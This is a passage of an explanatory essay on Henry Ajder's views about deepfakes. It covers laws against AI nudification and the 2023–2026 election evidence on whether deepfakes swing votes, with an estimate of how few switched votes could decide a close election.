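The US Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, does some of what Ajder asked for. It makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including AI-generated ones, so victims don't have to bring their own lawsuits. It also requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, and gave them until May 2026 to set up a process for this. However, the law mostly covers publication, and it doesn't ban nudification apps or stop someone from making a fake nude of a colleague and keeping it private.

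Ajder had discussed that last case with Jezebel. He leaned against the view that punishing people for making an image they never share amounts to policing fantasy, because making the image may itself violate the person's dignity, and the image could do great harm if it got out. He stopped short of saying that making one must be a crime, but said it should at least be "highly discouraged".

Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that generate sexually explicit or intimate content without consent, or child sexual abuse material, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*. The ban also applies to companies that put a system on the market without reasonable measures to prevent such images, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026), so it could cover a general chatbot like Grok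 as well as apps built for the purpose. Companies face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

A day after the EU's ban on AI nudification took effect, nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible there, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One day is too short to judge a law, but anonymous operators outside Europe may not care much about a fine. The ban seems more likely to change the behaviour of large companies that could lose European revenue, and of the sites' suppliers if regulators pursue them.

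The wording of the AI Act's new ban may also leave a gap. Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) quotes the ban as covering realistic material that shows an identifiable person's "intimate parts" or the person in "sexually explicit activities". Many of the Grok pictures put women in bikinis, and it is unclear whether those would count. 404 Media's *Subtlefakes* describes another kind of image spreading on X, in which someone edits a real photo of an actress to make her dress slightly more revealing. These images are more believable than fake nudes and easier to make with mainstream tools, and most probably fall outside the ban.

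## How did his view of election deepfakes change as generative tools spread, and has it held up?

Two years after the 2020 election, Ajder said in The Atlantic's *We Haven’t Seen the Worst of Fake News* (2022) that there had still been "nothing like what people have been really fearing", by which he meant a hyperrealistic video of a presidential candidate that swings major voting areas. He thought this was mostly because deepfakes were expensive, hard to make and often disappointing, so someone who wanted to mislead voters did better with a cruder fake.

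This explanation would fail once deepfakes became cheap and convincing, and Ajder could see the tools changing. Many of the deepfakes that alarmed people in 2018 came from two competing programs, one that made images and one that tried to spot the fakes. Developers had to train them on a particular kind of image, such as a face in profile. The image generators of 2022 had learned from hundreds of millions of captioned pictures, so anyone could type a description and get a matching image. They were among the first generative tools, AI systems that make images, audio or video from a short instruction. Ajder said the faces they made were "far more dynamic and realistic and customizable".

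### From "overblown" to "the jury is still out"

In 2019 Ajder had called much of the deepfake coverage sensational, but around the end of 2023 he revised his view. "Concerns about the electoral impact were overblown until this year," he said in Today in the Markets' *The rising threat to democracy of AI-powered disinformation*, adding that things had then moved faster than anyone expected. "This year" was most likely 2023, because another analyst in the article calls 2023 the "primer" for the elections to come. Ajder was now saying that the worry had become reasonable, though he did not claim that a deepfake had decided an election.

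Two days before Slovakia's September 2023 election, a recording spread in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to plot to buy votes. The other voice supposedly belonged to Monika Tódová, a well-known journalist, according to Transitions' *Deepfake Menace Hit Slovak Elections* (2023). Fact-checkers judged the recording an AI fake, but it came out during a moratorium on election reporting, which made it harder to debunk. Šimečka lost to Robert Fico, a pro-Russian populist. Ajder said in Fortune (2024) that voters might understandably fall for such a clip, because people are "much more used to judging with our eyes than with our ears".

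By June 2024, a month before the UK's general election, he had taken a more cautious position. He told TechInformed it was "fair to say" that this would be the country's first deepfake election, since the tools were now mature and easy to get. But he said "the jury is still out" on whether deepfakes would swing votes, and no study had concluded that a deepfake cost an MP their seat.

He also called voice audio "by far the most potent" kind of deepfake. An audio clip gives people less to judge than a video does, and a forger can present it as a leak, which journalists struggle to verify. Several prominent cases fit this, including a fake clip of the Labour leader Keir Starmer berating his assistants, which circulated during the party's 2023 conference. However, in the 2020 experiment with invented Elizabeth Warren scandals, audio deceived hardly more people than video did. That experiment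 didn't test audio presented as a leak, but "by far" still seems too strong.

### The Sadiq Khan recording

In November 2023 a fake recording circulated in which London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, seemed to call for pro-Palestinian marches on Remembrance Day, when Britain honours its war dead. Ajder told TechInformed that this was potentially one of the most damaging kinds of deepfake, because its maker had picked an inflammatory subject at a tense moment. He thought Khan was right to worry about violence, but doubted that the recording would have affected the mayoral election. He thought it would embolden its intended audience but not change their votes, because they already believed such things about Khan.

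This distinction matters because a few hundred angry people can start a riot but usually can't decide an election in a city of nine million. Khan won in May 2024 by about 276,000 votes, but the result is a poor test of Ajder's reasoning because the fake came out six months earlier. In a closer race, a clip that reached only people who already opposed a candidate could still affect the result if it made more of them vote.

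### His comments in 2025 and 2026

By October 2025 Ajder was commenting on fakes that were hardly meant to deceive. The New York Times' *How Trump Is Using Fake Imagery to Attack Enemies and Rouse Supporters* (2025) counted at least 62 posts in which Donald Trump had shared AI-generated images or videos since late 2022. One showed him as a fighter pilot dropping excrement on protesters. Ajder described this as a new, international form of political messaging, "clearly fake" and absurd in tone but often still making a political point. But when Trump posted a fake video of Barack Obama being arrested, a few users asked whether it was real.

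Ajder does not appear to have gone further than his June 2024 verdict on whether deepfakes swing votes. His 2026 remarks about Grok concerned sexual images.

### How the 2023 and 2024 elections turned out

The evidence from 2024 fits that June verdict better than his concession a few months earlier. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed cases that WIRED had collected from that year's elections and found no deceptive intent in 39 of them. For each of the other 39, they estimated that making similar content without AI, for example by hiring a video editor or a voice actor, would have cost a few hundred dollars at most.

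So most of these deceptions didn't need AI, but AI may still have made a difference. Ajder argues that a little friction deters someone from faking a nude of a classmate. If so, it should also deter someone from faking a politician's voice for fun, and generative tools have removed most of that friction.

Broader counts were also low. CIVICUS's *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation* cites an international scientific panel that found 215 instances of deepfake election disinformation across 50 countries in 2024, about four per country. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, counted 16 AI-enabled falsehoods that went viral during the campaign for the UK election that Ajder had agreed to call a deepfake election. These low counts, like the lack of known cases in 2019, are better evidence about widely seen fakes than about fakes shared in private chats.

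Simon and Altay (2025) concluded in *Don't Panic (Yet)* that people had overestimated generative AI's influence on election results, and that traditional sources of influence overshadowed it in 2024. One of their reasons is that mass persuasion is hard with any technology. A better fake doesn't help much if it doesn't reach undecided voters, or if they have stronger reasons for their choice.

Recorded Future (2024) disagreed, saying that deepfakes of public figures had produced "tangible impacts on election outcomes". The company sells intelligence about security threats, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion. Its claim is also stronger than the Munich Security Conference's assessment of Slovakia. The conference called Slovakia perhaps the most concerning case but considered the effect of the recording there uncertain.

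Šimečka led in the exit polls for the Slovak vote and then lost, as some accounts mention, but this isn't evidence that the recording worked. Exit polls survey people who have just voted, in this case two days after the recording came out, so any effect on them should already have shown up in the polls. Fico's party finished about five percentage points ahead. To produce that gap, the recording would have had to move roughly one voter in 40 from Šimečka's party to Fico's.

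In *Beyond the deepfake hype*, De Nadal and Jančárik (2024) point to other features of the Slovak case, including low public trust and politicians who spread misinformation themselves. They warn against both exaggerating and playing down the role of deepfakes. People may be more willing to believe a fake recording about election rigging in a country where many already suspect that elections are rigged.

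### Elections in 2025 and 2026

Citron's scenario of a fake just before the vote came closest to happening in Ireland. During the 2025 presidential election, a deepfake video showed the candidate Catherine Connolly announcing that she was withdrawing and that the election was off. It urged her supporters not to vote. She won anyway, with about 63% of first-preference votes. *UK Election Watchdog Develops AI System to Flag Deepfakes Within 3 Hours* (Ball, 2026) reports that Vijay Rangarajan, head of the UK's Electoral Commission, thought a similar fake in a British election would "move a significant amount of votes". The video could have cost Connolly thousands of votes without changing the winner, so her landslide doesn't refute him. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, points out that corrections in the last days of a campaign may not reach the people who saw the fake.

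*Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues, 2025) classed 5.86% of the election-related images it examined on X, Bluesky and Reddit as deepfakes. Most were harmless, and the harmful ones drew little attention. The paper uses "deepfake" for AI-generated images in general, so the share that misrepresented a real person was presumably lower. Political deepfakes have continued to spread since the election. A McGill University study found at least 293 social media accounts using them to spread divisive political content (Serapio, 2026, *AI deepfakes use Canadian influencers’ faces to spread political disinformation*), though that count doesn't measure how many people believed the content.

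The use of AI was much heavier in Hungary. The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO) describes an "unprecedented level" of AI-generated manipulation by the government before the 2026 election, which the governing party, Fidesz, lost. The defeat shows that using fakes on a large scale doesn't guarantee victory, though Fidesz might have lost by more without them.

In the US, deepfakes became an ordinary campaign tool. Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026) describes an advert by the Republican Party's Senate campaign arm in which James Talarico, a Democratic candidate in Texas, seems to call radicalised white men the country's greatest domestic terrorist threat, in a video he never filmed. Ajder argued in 2022 that deepfakes cost too much and looked too poor to be worth making. That no longer holds now that a national party is willing to use one in an advert.

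The safeguards on generative tools were also patchy. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes tests by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, in which chatbots consistently rejected conspiracy theories about elections, but most could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made it themselves. *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026) reports that experts were worried not only about voters believing fakes but also about them doubting real footage, the danger Ajder put first in 2019.

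The day before the US midterms of 3 November, Badgi (2026) wrote in *Deepfakes Are Dominating Global Elections, and Regulation Is Playing Catch-Up* that deepfakes were "increasingly prevalent" in elections worldwide. A month after the vote, it is too early for good research on whether deepfakes changed any result. Linzer and Harper (2025) had already warned in *Countdown to the Midterms* that the lack of a catastrophe in 2024 should not be "mistaken for stability". Their warning is reasonable, because the tools available in 2024 were worse than those available two years later.

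### How small an effect could decide an election?

Ajder argued in 2024 that no study had shown that a deepfake caused anyone to lose a seat. This is true, but it is weak evidence that deepfakes have no effect, because an effect can decide a close election and still be far too small for a study to find.

Joe Biden's victory in 2020 shows how few votes can decide a presidential election. In the official returns he won Arizona, Georgia and Wisconsin by a combined 42,918 votes (people often quote 44,000, from earlier counts). If he had lost all three, he and Trump would have tied in the Electoral College at 269 each. The House of Representatives would then have chosen the president, with one vote per state delegation, and Republicans controlled most delegations. Trump could have carried all three states if about 21,500 Biden voters there had switched to him, since each switch narrows the margin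 by two votes.

| State | Biden's margin | Votes cast | Switches needed | Share of voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | 10,457 | 3.39 million | 5,229 | 0.15% |
| Georgia | 11,779 | 5.00 million | 5,890 | 0.12% |
| Wisconsin | 20,682 | 3.30 million | 10,342 | 0.31% |
| All three | 42,918 | 11.69 million | 21,461 | 0.18% |

Fewer than one voter in 500 would have had to switch. A typical poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three percentage points, roughly 17 times that share.

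An experiment can do better, but it would still need too many people. Suppose researchers show a deepfake to one group and not to another, and it changes the votes of 0.18% of the people who see it. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual level of statistical significance, they would need about 1.2 million people in each group. If only a tenth of voters saw the fake, it would have to change 1.8% of their votes to have the same effect on the election. Detecting that would still take about 12,000 people per group, more than twice the entire sample in the Warren experiment.

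In The Atlantic, Ajder raised a different problem with experiments. He said the deepfakes in these trials were still "on the cusp of uncanniness", and that a laboratory can't easily reproduce how social media amplifies a clip. Studying real voters is also difficult, as the Khan recording illustrates, because people who come across a fake about a politician often disliked that politician already. Researchers therefore can't simply compare them with everyone else.

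A fake can also discourage people from voting. Each person who stays home changes the margin by only one vote, so nearly 43,000 Biden voters across the three states would have had to do so, but persuading someone not to vote may be easier than persuading them to switch sides. In January 2024, up to 25,000 New Hampshire voters received calls in an AI imitation of Biden's voice before the state's primary. That is more than twice his 2020 margin in Georgia, although most people who got the calls presumably voted as they had planned. Michigan Public (2024) reported that the Democratic consultant behind the calls said he wanted to raise the alarm about AI, and that regulators fined him $6 million.

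The same arithmetic applies to anything else that could move one voter in 500, such as bad weather or an ordinary attack advert, and fakes aimed at opposing candidates might partly cancel out. So it gives no reason to think that deepfakes have decided an election, or that they are more likely to do so than other lies. The lack of positive findings is also better evidence against large effects than small ones, because researchers would have had a reasonable chance of noticing a large effect. In 2019, people mostly predicted large effects.

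### Sexual deepfakes of women in politics

Another weakness of Ajder's contrast between election deepfakes and image abuse is that some deepfakes are both. The 2019 count sorted videos into pornographic and non-pornographic, so a sexual deepfake of a politician would have been counted as pornographic and added nothing to the apparent political threat.

Such deepfakes are common. In 2024 the American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, searched deepfake sites for members of Congress and found more than 35,000 mentions of sexual material depicting 26 of them, 25 of whom were women. IBTimes UK reported that the sexualised images WIRED found on Grok in 2026 included some of Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. They were part of a set of videos showing partly clothed women trapped in a giant man's fist.

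These fakes can do political damage even if they persuade no voters. CIVICUS warns that sexualised falsehoods deter women from taking part in politics. A woman who sees what happens to female politicians may decide not to stand, and one already in office may stop speaking online or leave at the next election. A study of vote shares would miss these effects because it only includes the candidates who stood.

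The deterrent effect is hard to measure for a similar reason. Researchers can ask women in politics whether abuse has made them think of quitting, but it is much harder to find women who never applied, or to separate the effect of deepfakes from that of the threats and insults female politicians already received. We therefore don't know how many women sexual deepfakes have kept out of politics. But they cause harm more directly than the fake in Citron's scenario, since the harm doesn't depend on a close race, good timing or anyone believing the video is real.
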